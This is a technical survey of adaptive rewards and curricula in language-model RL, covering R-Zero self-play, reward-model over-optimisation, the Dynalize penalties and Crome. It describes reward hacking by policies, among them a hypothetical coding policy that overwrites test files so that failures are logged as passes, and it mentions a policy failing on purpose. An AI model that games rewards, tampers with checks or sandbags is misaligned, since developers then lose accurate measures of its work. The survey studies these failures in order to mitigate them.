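*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients in the traditional idea of computational curiosity: a predictor that can learn, updates to it from current experience, a reward for the resulting improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. A bonus for improbable text lacks the third ingredient, because it rewards surprise whether or not the model's predictions improve.

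### Curricula that prefer middling success

A curriculum can come to favour noise without any explicit bonus. Many curricula score each task by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. The score is 0 for tasks the policy always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) give an intuitive reason for this in *No Regrets*. An attempt provides a success to learn from with probability p, and the room left for improvement is 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is a rough estimate of the expected improvement. Tasks of middling difficulty are also more likely to produce the contrast between correct and incorrect answers that language-model training often relies on (*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, 2026).

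But p(1 − p) is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, and it is just as high when the verdict is random. Suppose a curriculum has 900 sound tasks and 100 broken ones, whose answer keys change at random on every attempt so that any answer passes half the time. (A unit test that fails at random half the time would have the same effect.) The policy starts with p = 0.5 on every task and improves on the sound ones, but it can't improve on the broken ones.

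The table shows what share of training goes to broken tasks under two rules. The first samples tasks in proportion to p(1 − p). The second keeps tasks that the policy solves in three to seven of ten attempts.

| Success rate on sound tasks | p(1 − p) for a sound task | Broken share, sampling by p(1 − p) | Broken share, keeping 3 to 7 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 24% | 59% |
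| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 74% | over 99% |

Uniform sampling would have kept the share of broken tasks at 10% throughout. The curriculum does worse because it responds to the policy's progress, dropping each sound task the policy masters and sampling broken ones in its place.

Fixed but wrong answer keys behave differently. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong key *active* if the policy can produce the wrong answer and *inactive* if it can't. With an inactive key, the success rate is 0, so the curriculum rightly skips the task. With an active key, the policy sometimes earns the reward by giving the wrong answer, so the success rate may be middling. The curriculum then keeps selecting the task until the policy has learned the error and the task looks mastered.

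Experiments with wrong answer keys give a rough guide to how much noise a policy can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, test performance in most settings stayed close to that with clean answers. At 50%, Llama models got worse at maths and science, while Qwen models kept their gains in those subjects with as many as 70% replaced. Random verdicts may well do less damage than consistently wrong ones, so these thresholds don't carry over exactly. However, a task set in which 10% of the tasks are broken might be harmless at first and become harmful as the curriculum concentrates on those tasks.

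A developer usually estimates p from a handful of attempts. This doesn't change the proportional shares much, because using n attempts multiplies every task's expected score by the same factor, 1 − 1/n, but it makes the labels on individual tasks unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined prompts that earlier work had called unlearnable and found that which prompts got that label depended heavily on how the set was constructed. The prompts did improve during training, at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

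Scoring tasks by learning progress, the change in p, can help here too, because broken tasks then have an expected score of 0. But with 20 attempts before and 20 after, the measured change on a task near p = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, which would easily hide a real gain of 5 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a related idea to train a model that writes tasks, rewarding it for where a task moves the solver instead of how hard the task is.

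### When one model sets tasks for another

The number of broken tasks in the example stays at 100, but a model that writes the tasks can produce more broken ones if training rewards it for middling success.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. There is no answer key. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match this label, the Challenger's reward is

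1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The researchers keep those where three to seven of the ten answers match the label and train the Solver to give the majority answer. Then the cycle repeats.

A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The accuracy of the labels fell from the start. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, it was 79% in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini as the judge, it was 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in the fourth round. The two judges' figures differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both sets of figures fall steeply.

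Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions, noting that the first round's Solver scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third. But flawed questions could produce the same pattern, because a Solver is unlikely to match GPT-4o's answer to a question that has no definite answer.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for flawed questions directly by having a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds for missing conditions, contradictions and similar faults. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, 27.6% were valid, which means an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass.

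Huang and colleagues intended the filter partly to improve quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. Removing it lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 47.4. The filter discards the most incoherent questions and those too easy to teach much, which seems to help in the early rounds. But by the fifth round, many of the easy questions it discards are sound, and many of the questions it keeps are flawed.

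To test whether the flawed questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained two Solvers on matched sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The Solver trained on the repaired set reached a final average of 49.9 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the one trained on the original set and 46.2 for the untrained model. Training on the original set, in which 40% of the questions were invalid, therefore gave almost no benefit. The repairs relied on a stronger model's judgement, so some of the gain may come from better questions in general.

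Noise is probably not the only cause of the collapse. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until label accuracy had fallen to 49%. Repetition may also contribute. Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. The repetition penalty compared only wording, so it split the largest type into 22 clusters and penalised each one lightly.

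R-Quest trains the Solver to reject invalid questions and penalises the Challenger when more than half of the Solver's responses reject its question. It also withholds the reward for questions that repeat the same underlying task. After ten rounds, the model trained with R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the untrained model, while the one trained with R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. The Solver learned to recognise invalid questions by training on examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, so the method relies on outside evidence about the goal, collected once before the cycle begins.

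Without outside evidence of this kind, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, fit a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this *learnable information gain* reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, so it could serve as a signal to stop. They also use it to give surprising samples more weight in training, which is riskier because it could favour noise, much as a prediction-error bonus does. With a perfect fit, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, and more random text has higher entropy.

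Other successors to R-Zero change how questions are checked. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several Solvers and adds a reward for questions on which their majority answers differ. This may find questions that are hard for a good reason, but a question with two equally natural readings could also split the Solvers. *WIST* (2026) has the Challenger write questions and answers from web documents that the Solver can't see, and penalises invalid ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger human-written examples. The last two methods still favour tasks of middling difficulty, so they depend on the outside material to keep flawed questions rare.

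The same decline appears in models that work with images. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated label accuracy of a method called VisPlay fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about video, computes its labels by running programs. Majority voting would have assigned the wrong label to 52.5% of its 7,420 groups of answers.

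*Absolute Zero* (2025) likewise has the model set itself coding tasks and checks the answers by running code. This removes most label errors, but a task with an accurate label can still teach nothing. Suppose the Solver has to predict the last digit of a number that a program scrambles with a cryptographic hash. The answer is easy to check, but a Solver that can't run the program will be right about 10% of the time, however long it trains. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows that a Challenger's reward of this general kind peaks at a particular success rate, about 20% in its setting. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent Challenger can win the game in several ways without the Solver learning anything useful. If the hash task had five possible answers instead of ten, the Solver would be right 20% of the time by guessing, and the Challenger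 would earn close to the highest reward.

### Regret instead of success

*Environment design*, in which an algorithm chooses the levels that an agent trains on, could in principle avoid the broken tasks. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. An impossible level has no regret, because no agent could do better. A task with a random answer key also has none, because the best possible success rate is 0.5 and the policy already achieves it. A curriculum based on exact regret would therefore ignore all 100 broken tasks from the start.

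Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best achievable return, which is rarely known. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its performance as a stand-in. Averaged over many attempts, both agents would pass a coin-toss task half the time, and the estimated regret would correctly be 0. If the estimate uses the second agent's best attempt instead, lucky guesses can raise it above 0 even though neither agent is more skilled.

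Rutherford and colleagues examine two other common estimates. One, called *MaxMC*, subtracts the return the agent expects from the highest return it has had on the level. In the example with 1,000 tasks, if the agent's expectations are accurate and each task has a single step, a broken task always scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a sound one scores 1 − p. If the curriculum samples in proportion to these scores, the broken share is 53% when p reaches 0.95 and 85% at 0.99, higher than with p(1 − p). The other estimate, *positive value loss*, averages the amounts by which returns exceed the agent's expectations. Under the same assumptions it equals p(1 − p), so the broken shares are again 37% and 74%.

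In practice, they found a different failure. In a simulated robot-navigation task, they collected 2,500 levels with success rates p spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compared the estimates with p(1 − p). MaxMC did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it varied so much that it prioritised many levels the agent had already solved. They suspect that the agent, which sees only part of its surroundings, predicts its own returns badly. Every level in these experiments had deterministic dynamics, so the estimates could not have favoured random outcomes.

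They also tried a score of 1 − p, which is close to true regret if every level is solvable. It did about as well as their own method when restricted to solvable levels, but poorly without the restriction, because an impossible level always scores 1. Their p(1 − p) has the advantage of giving such levels a score of 0.

Rutherford and colleagues' own method tries out thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and by default draws half of each training batch from them and half from new random levels. In the example, a list of the top 100 tasks would contain only broken ones once the policy's success on sound tasks rose above 0.5. The random half of each batch would limit the broken tasks' overall share to 55%. Rutherford and colleagues say that the method applies only where outcomes are deterministic and binary. For continuous rewards, they suggest using the variance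 of rewards instead, but in a random environment that variance would include the noise.

A curriculum that maximises exact regret can also favour levels where the agent can't improve. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a pair of levels where every policy has a regret of B on one or the other at least half the time. This could happen if the right action differs between them and the agent can't tell which one it is in. The best policy mixes the two actions and has an average regret of B/2, which further training can't reduce. The curriculum may keep returning to that pair, much as a curious agent keeps watching the television, and neglect other levels where the agent has less regret but could still improve.

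### Wider coverage, same reward

The case for adaptive curricula is stronger when the tasks are sound. In the navigation experiments, all the methods had similar average success rates on random solvable levels, but the one based on p(1 − p) did better on each method's hardest levels. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training the Challenger raised the 4-billion-parameter Solver's maths average to 49.9, compared with 45.0 when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions.

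Part of the benefit comes from learning tasks in a workable order. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. When the lengths increased smoothly, success on shorter numbers helped the models learn to multiply longer ones, even without an explicit schedule. When there were large gaps between lengths, the models made no progress on the longer problems for long periods and sometimes remained stuck. An adaptive curriculum can supply intermediate problems as the policy becomes ready for them. However, *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* found that while moderately harder problems can improve performance, raising the difficulty further doesn't reliably help.

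Wider coverage can also reduce extremal error. Suppose the goal is to multiply numbers of any length, but the training problems use numbers of at most three digits. Success on those problems is a proxy for the wider skill, and may not predict it on longer numbers, for instance if the policy has memorised patterns that work only on short ones. Adding problems with six-digit numbers extends the range over which the proxy is accurate, provided the checker marks them correctly.

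A curriculum doesn't correct the checker's mistakes, and can hide them. Suppose the checker for some task accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. While the policy is learning to use the phrase, it succeeds only some of the time, and the curriculum gives it more practice. Once the policy always uses the phrase, p = 1 and the curriculum drops the task as mastered, although the policy may never have solved it. The success rate would be the same if the policy had really mastered the task, so a developer would have to regrade answers to some of the dropped tasks with a better checker. A policy could also fail on purpose, which would make its success rate understate its ability.

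## Causal Goodhart: when retraining works as an experiment

A curriculum changes what the policy practises, but if the reward favours the wrong feature, more practice only reinforces that feature. Retraining the reward model can sometimes correct the mistake. When a policy exaggerates a feature, it produces answers in which the feature no longer correlates with quality. This is a kind of experiment, and the labels on the new answers are its results. How much a developer can learn from it depends on how the policy changes its answers and where the labels come from.

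### Paying for length

Gao and colleagues illustrate causal Goodhart with answers whose length and quality have a common cause, such as informativeness. A reward model trained on these answers may treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better.

To put numbers on this, let an answer's quality equal its informativeness, I, and let its length be

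L = I + noise,

where I and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the reward model sees only length. The weight that best predicts quality is the covariance of quality and length divided by the variance of length, which is 1/2. The policy therefore earns 0.5 for each extra unit of length, even if the extra words add nothing.

Now suppose the policy pads its answers by amounts that have variance 4 and are independent of everything else. The variance of length rises to 6, but the covariance of length with quality is still 1. If the developer refits the reward model to accurate labels on the new answers, the weight on length drops to 1/6. With a KL penalty of fixed strength, the incentive to pad is then a third of what it was. Some incentive remains because longer answers are still more informative on average, so the best prediction of quality still gives length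 positive weight.

If the policy instead adds 4 units of padding to every answer, refitting on the new answers changes only the constant term. The weight stays at 0.5, so each further unit of padding still adds 0.5 to the score. To reveal the padding's effect, the developer can refit on a pool of equal numbers of padded and unpadded answers. Padding in the pool is either 0 or 4, with variance 4, so the weight again falls to 1/6.

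This assumes that raters score each answer separately. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and if both answers in a pair come from the same policy, equal padding cancels out. The weight then stays at 0.5 however many old and new pairs the developer pools. If each pair compares a padded answer with an unpadded one, the fitted weight is 0.1. The pooled labels in Wolf and colleagues' iterated training came from same-policy pairs, so they might not have revealed a habit that affected every answer equally.

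Padding is also harder to detect when it is correlated with quality. Independent padding with variance 1 would cut the weight to 1/3. But if the policy pads each answer by I plus a constant, so that the most informative answers get the most padding, the weight falls only to 0.4.

These figures hold only if the labels measure quality. If the raters give an extra 0.3 per unit of length, the fitted weight won't fall below 0.3, however much the padding varies.

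### When retraining settles

Each refit changes how much the policy pads, which changes the data for the next refit. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies loops of this kind, in which a model's predictions influence the data it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that considers a customer likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

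They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. This work introduced the term *performatively stable* for a model that retraining leaves unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. The two can differ because retraining ignores how a new model would change the data.

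Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves in the parameters, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

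The padding example can show both outcomes. Suppose the policy restarts from unpadded answers each round and pads each one by w · k, where w is the current weight on length and k measures how easy that answer is to pad. Let k have variance 16 and be independent of informativeness and noise. The next fitted weight is then

1/(2 + 16w²).

Starting from 0.5, the weight goes to 0.17, 0.41, 0.21 and 0.37, and settles at about 0.295. If the variance of k is 100, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.46 and 0.04. When the weight is low, the policy barely pads, so the new answers contain little evidence against length. The refitted model then gives length more weight again, and the padding returns. Keeping old answers in the training data would preserve that evidence.

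In the version that settles, the stable weight isn't the best one even for prediction. The performative risk is lowest at a weight of 0.25, where the mean squared error is 0.688, compared with 0.705 at the stable weight. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the loss similar to those above, the stable and optimal models are close when the data depend only weakly on the model.

The optimal model may not be what a developer wants either. In one of their examples, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and its prediction shifts the coin's bias in the same direction. With one choice of parameters, the stable model correctly gives the likelier side a probability of 0.75. The optimal model predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. It has a lower squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. Similarly, a reward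 model could achieve a low error by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to score.

A stable reward model can also keep rewarding the wrong feature. If the policy pads every answer equally, the refitted weight is 0.5 in every round, so the model is stable once its constant term has adjusted. It then predicts quality as well as before but still rewards padding.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could shift three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the shifts were small and diverged when they were large. A version that took one small training step per round also converged for small shifts, even though none of its settings met the theoretical condition, so retraining can converge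 where the theory doesn't guarantee it. For any one classifier, every applicant shifted a given feature by the same amount, as in the equal-padding case. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the classifier had stopped rewarding the shifts.

The theorem doesn't cover most reward models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) brings the theory closer to realistic models by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. That seems right for reward models, since two networks whose scores match on every answer have the same effect on the policy.

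### Gaming and improvement

Even a weight of 1/6 rewards padding, so a developer who wants better answers also has to consider how the policy will earn the reward. Performative prediction mostly leaves this out. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the framework assumes the data respond smoothly to the model and doesn't describe the goals of the people behind the data.

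*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) models those people as weighing the benefit of a higher score against the cost of changing their features. A scoring rule encourages *improvement* if the average true quality rises after everyone has responded to it, and *gaming* otherwise.

Their running example is an employer who scores software engineers partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, rewarding contributions improves the applicants. If skilled people just tend to contribute more, the reward increases contributions but not skill. The employer's existing records could look much the same in both cases.

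It is tempting to conclude that a reward should use only features that cause quality, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. A cause X raises quality, and quality raises a visible feature Z, which is all the rule scores. Suppose that raising X by a and Z by b costs

½(1.25a² − ab + b²),

so that changing both together is cheaper than the separate costs would suggest. The best response is to raise Z by 1.25 and X by 0.5, and quality rises by 0.5 even though the rule never looks at X. If the cost is ½(a² + b²), people change only Z and quality stays where it was. If the middle term is +ab, they lower X by 0.5 and quality falls.

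By the same reasoning, rewarding length would improve answers if finding more to say were the policy's easiest way to write more. That may be true for some questions, but it is usually easier for the policy to repeat itself.

Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to discover which features cause which, so no such method can avoid the causal problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) addresses this problem with a learning algorithm that accounts for how people's features change in response to the rule and how those changes affect their true outcomes.

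For a reward model, then, more labels on ordinary answers generally won't settle whether length matters. That requires changing the length of answers while leaving the rest alone. A policy in training sometimes does this by accident, but a developer can also do it deliberately, without waiting for training to expose the weakness.

### Penalties written during training

Another possibility is to leave the reward model alone and penalise each exploit as it appears. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. At training step t, an answer y to a prompt x earns

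r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y).

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum runs over the penalties active at that step, and h_j is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, λ is 0.5.

Every five steps, a large language model called the *proposer* reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores, the active penalties, and whether each answer scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for behaviour that raises the reward-model score but makes answers worse, and describes it in a form that a judge can check on a single answer. A proposal needs evidence from at least two prompts. A further check discards it if an active penalty already covers the behaviour. Each cycle adds at most one penalty. A smaller model then judges every training answer against the whole list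 of active penalties, called the *penalty buffer*. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The proposer adds some new evidence about the goal because it judges for itself whether a behaviour harms an answer. However, it only compares answers that the policy happened to write. If a good behaviour regularly accompanies high scores, the proposer could mistake it for an exploit.

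Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks for 200 steps each. In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The external test was MindEval, which rates conversations with 50 simulated patients from 1 to 6. In the creative-writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from human preferences between stories. The external test was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored from 0 to 100.

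| Task and training reward | Best external score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the policy with penalties ended with a lower reward-model score and a higher external score than the one without. Its best external score was also higher, so stopping the other run at its peak would not have matched it. Its external score still fell after the peak, but by less than half as much as without penalties.

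The counselling comparison used one run per condition. The proposer, GLM 5.2, also simulated the patients and judged the conversations in the main evaluation. Scores from two other judges on the same conversations showed similar or larger gaps at the end of training, so bias in the judge is a less likely explanation. However, the simulated patients were the same.

Much of the improvement was in style. MindEval averages five criteria, and about half of the late gap between the two policies comes from the one that covers natural language and avoiding repeated phrases and templates. The policy with penalties also scored higher on the other four, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

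The clearest example of a spreading habit is opening replies with "Okay". With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until step 47, when a penalty for conversational filler that included "Okay, so" among its examples entered the buffer. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and the replies that psychologists preferred may have tended to sound conversational. The habit becomes a problem when the policy uses it regardless of what the patient has said.

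In the creative-writing task, the policy without penalties eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story. Habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

By the end of counselling training, over 90% of replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the 20 behaviours that Dynalize had identified. Its replies averaged more than four of these behaviours each, compared with fewer than two for the policy with penalties. This comparison somewhat favours the policy with penalties, which had trained against the same list and the same judge, so the external scores are better evidence.

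Catching a habit early also helps, because the policy learns nothing from a penalty that applies to all 16 answers to a prompt, just as it learns nothing from a rubric criterion that every sampled answer fails. If 60% of answers opened with "Okay", most prompts would still have some answers that didn't, and the policy could learn from the difference.

Dropping a penalty once the behaviour disappears can also let the behaviour return, much as padding did when the fitted weight alternated. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added to the buffer at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. A buffer that kept old penalties would avoid this, but the judge would have a longer list to check.

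Baldo and colleagues also tried training on several turns of conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have given repetition a lower score. But with the reward model alone, the external score still rose and then fell, and some of the same behaviors appeared, including asking several questions at once. Dynalize again kept the external score high.

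### Retraining on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of penalties to test whether correcting the reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling policy's training answers. The preferred answer in each pair triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, and the rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

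The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against it, the external score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Dynalize identified 15 exploits of the new reward model, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. But "stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name, and both include lecturing the patient and restating the patient's words at length.

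The nearly unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of whether the correction worked. In the padding example, a reward model with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 1/6 both score the longer of any two answers higher. On unpadded pairs, each scores the more informative answer higher 75% of the time, but the first rewards padding three times as much. A better check would have compared how the old and new models scored answers that differed only in the exploit.

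One of the new exploits suggests that the correction may have gone too far. The new reward model favoured some extremely short replies, such as "Night.", that ended conversations without warmth. Many of the original penalties were for unnecessary length, so the preferred answers in the new pairs were probably shorter on average. A reward model could learn to favour short replies from such pairs, because the two answers differed in many ways besides the exploit.

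The new pairs also contained no fresh judgements by psychologists. The old reward model selected the preferred answers from those it scored highly, so any error missing from the penalty list could pass into the new training data. Wolf and colleagues' retraining reduced over-optimisation, but it used new labels from the gold scorer and continued for several rounds. The counselling study therefore shows that one round of correction based on known exploits wasn't enough, but it didn't test several rounds of new expert labels.

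Still, it supports a modest version of the relocation argument. The policy shifted to weaknesses that the corrective data didn't cover, even though it had no influence over the developers' choice of data.

### Running the experiment in advance

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method designed to remove such weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. Crome divides an answer's features into *causal attributes*, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and *spurious attributes*, such as formatting, which only correlate with it.

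A language model lists the causal attributes for each question and rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. This trains it to respond to changes in each causal attribute.

Rewrites alone can't teach the reward model to ignore length, because a more informative rewrite is usually longer. Crome therefore also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, however long or well formatted, so the correct label is a tie. The training loss for these pairs is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes, since the answers already differ in many of them.

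Srivastava and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. It shows that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. The theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that causal attributes don't influence spurious ones, but informativeness does influence length. The unrelated questions are partly meant to address this problem.

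A 9-billion-parameter reward model trained with Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. With a different type of reward model, Crome did worse than RRM on a set of difficult chat comparisons, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%. On a test that rewords or clutters the text without changing its meaning, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Every version trained with tied pairs did better than training on the rewritten answers without them.

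Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. A stronger model preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. But choosing the best of 32 moves the policy at most ln 32, or about 3.5 nats, while the policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments sometimes moved more than 200. We therefore can't tell from this result whether Crome would hold up under long training, when a policy has time to find unusual weaknesses in the reward model.

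Crome also depends on the language model that lists the causal attributes. If the list leaves out candour, the rewrites won't train the reward model to reward candour. A reward model could also learn to ignore length in answers to the wrong question while still giving longer answers to the right question higher scores.

A developer could combine the two approaches. Once the proposer has spotted the "Okay" habit, a program could delete the word from a thousand replies and label each original and its edited version as a tie. These pairs would differ only in the exploit, unlike the pairs in the retraining test. For a habit like lecturing the patient, a language model could do the editing and psychologists could judge whether the shorter version was better.

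### When the policy changes the measurement

These repairs rely on a record of quality that the policy can't alter. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *metric manipulation* for changing the record itself, as the teacher does who changes the grades. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton builds a small reinforcement-learning problem of this type, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise help predict its reward.

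Metric manipulation is worse in an adaptive objective because the altered measurements become data for the next update. Suppose a coding policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are correct. In 400 of the 800 failures, it overwrites the test file so that the program records a pass, which brings the total in the log to 600 passes. If the developer fits the next reward model to this log, tampering will appear to guarantee success, since all 400 tampered attempts passed but only a third of the other 600 did. With accurate labels, the success rate for tampered attempts would be zero.

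More variation makes the problem worse when a policy tampers with records, because comparing the records it altered with those it didn't makes tampering appear to help a great deal. By contrast, when a policy pads some answers more than others, the labels show that padding doesn't help. Pooling doesn't reliably fix the tampering problem, because the false passes stay in the pool and influence every later reward model.

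This can happen even if the policy doesn't understand the scorer, though a policy that does could tamper more selectively. The developer can rerun a random sample of recorded passes with a clean copy of the tests, stored where the policy can't write to it. In this example, about two-thirds of the sample would fail. The developer would then have to rerun or discard the other records from that round, and from any earlier round in which the policy had the same access, before the next refit.

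## Rewards computed from the model's own confidence or agreement

Many problems have no stored answer to test against, so rerunning tests with a clean copy doesn't work for them. Some developers instead compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, using measures such as its confidence or how often its answers agree. These rewards adapt as the policy changes, but the updates are not goal-informed because they don't use the correct answers.

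### Three rewards without an answer key

Curiosity bonuses based on prediction error pay the learner for uncertainty, whereas these rewards pay it for certainty. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Self-certainty* measures how far those probabilities are from uniform:

(1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π_t),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, π_t is the policy's distribution for token t and U is the uniform distribution. The *entropy reward* is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

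−(1/T) · Σ H(π_t), where H(π_t) = −Σ π_t(v) ln π_t(v),

and the second sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Rewarding high self-certainty and rewarding low entropy can favor different policies. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, self-certainty is 1.19 and entropy is 0.43. If it gives two tokens 0.499 each and the others 0.001 each, self-certainty rises to 2.42, but entropy also rises, to 0.71. Self-certainty can therefore give a higher reward when the policy nearly rules out some tokens, even if it is split evenly between the others.

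The *majority-vote reward* uses only the final answers. It is 1 if an answer matches the most common one among the samples for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

A training step is much the same for all three. The policy writes several answers to each problem and the code scores them, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes for majority voting. A typical algorithm then subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes above-average answers more probable and the others less probable. The table shows invented rewards for four answers to one problem, with the difference from the average in brackets.

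| Final answer | Majority vote | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 (+0.25) | −0.30 (+0.05) | 9 (−1) |
| 12 | 1 (+0.25) | −0.40 (−0.05) | 11 (+1) |
| 12 | 1 (+0.25) | −0.50 (−0.15) | 10 (0) |
| 15 | 0 (−0.75) | −0.20 (+0.15) | 10 (0) |

Majority voting makes 12 more probable. If the correct answer is 15, an accurate answer key would have produced the opposite adjustments. The entropy reward favours 15 most, but only because the policy was most confident while writing it. Self-certainty favours the second answer for a similar reason.

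### Sharpening

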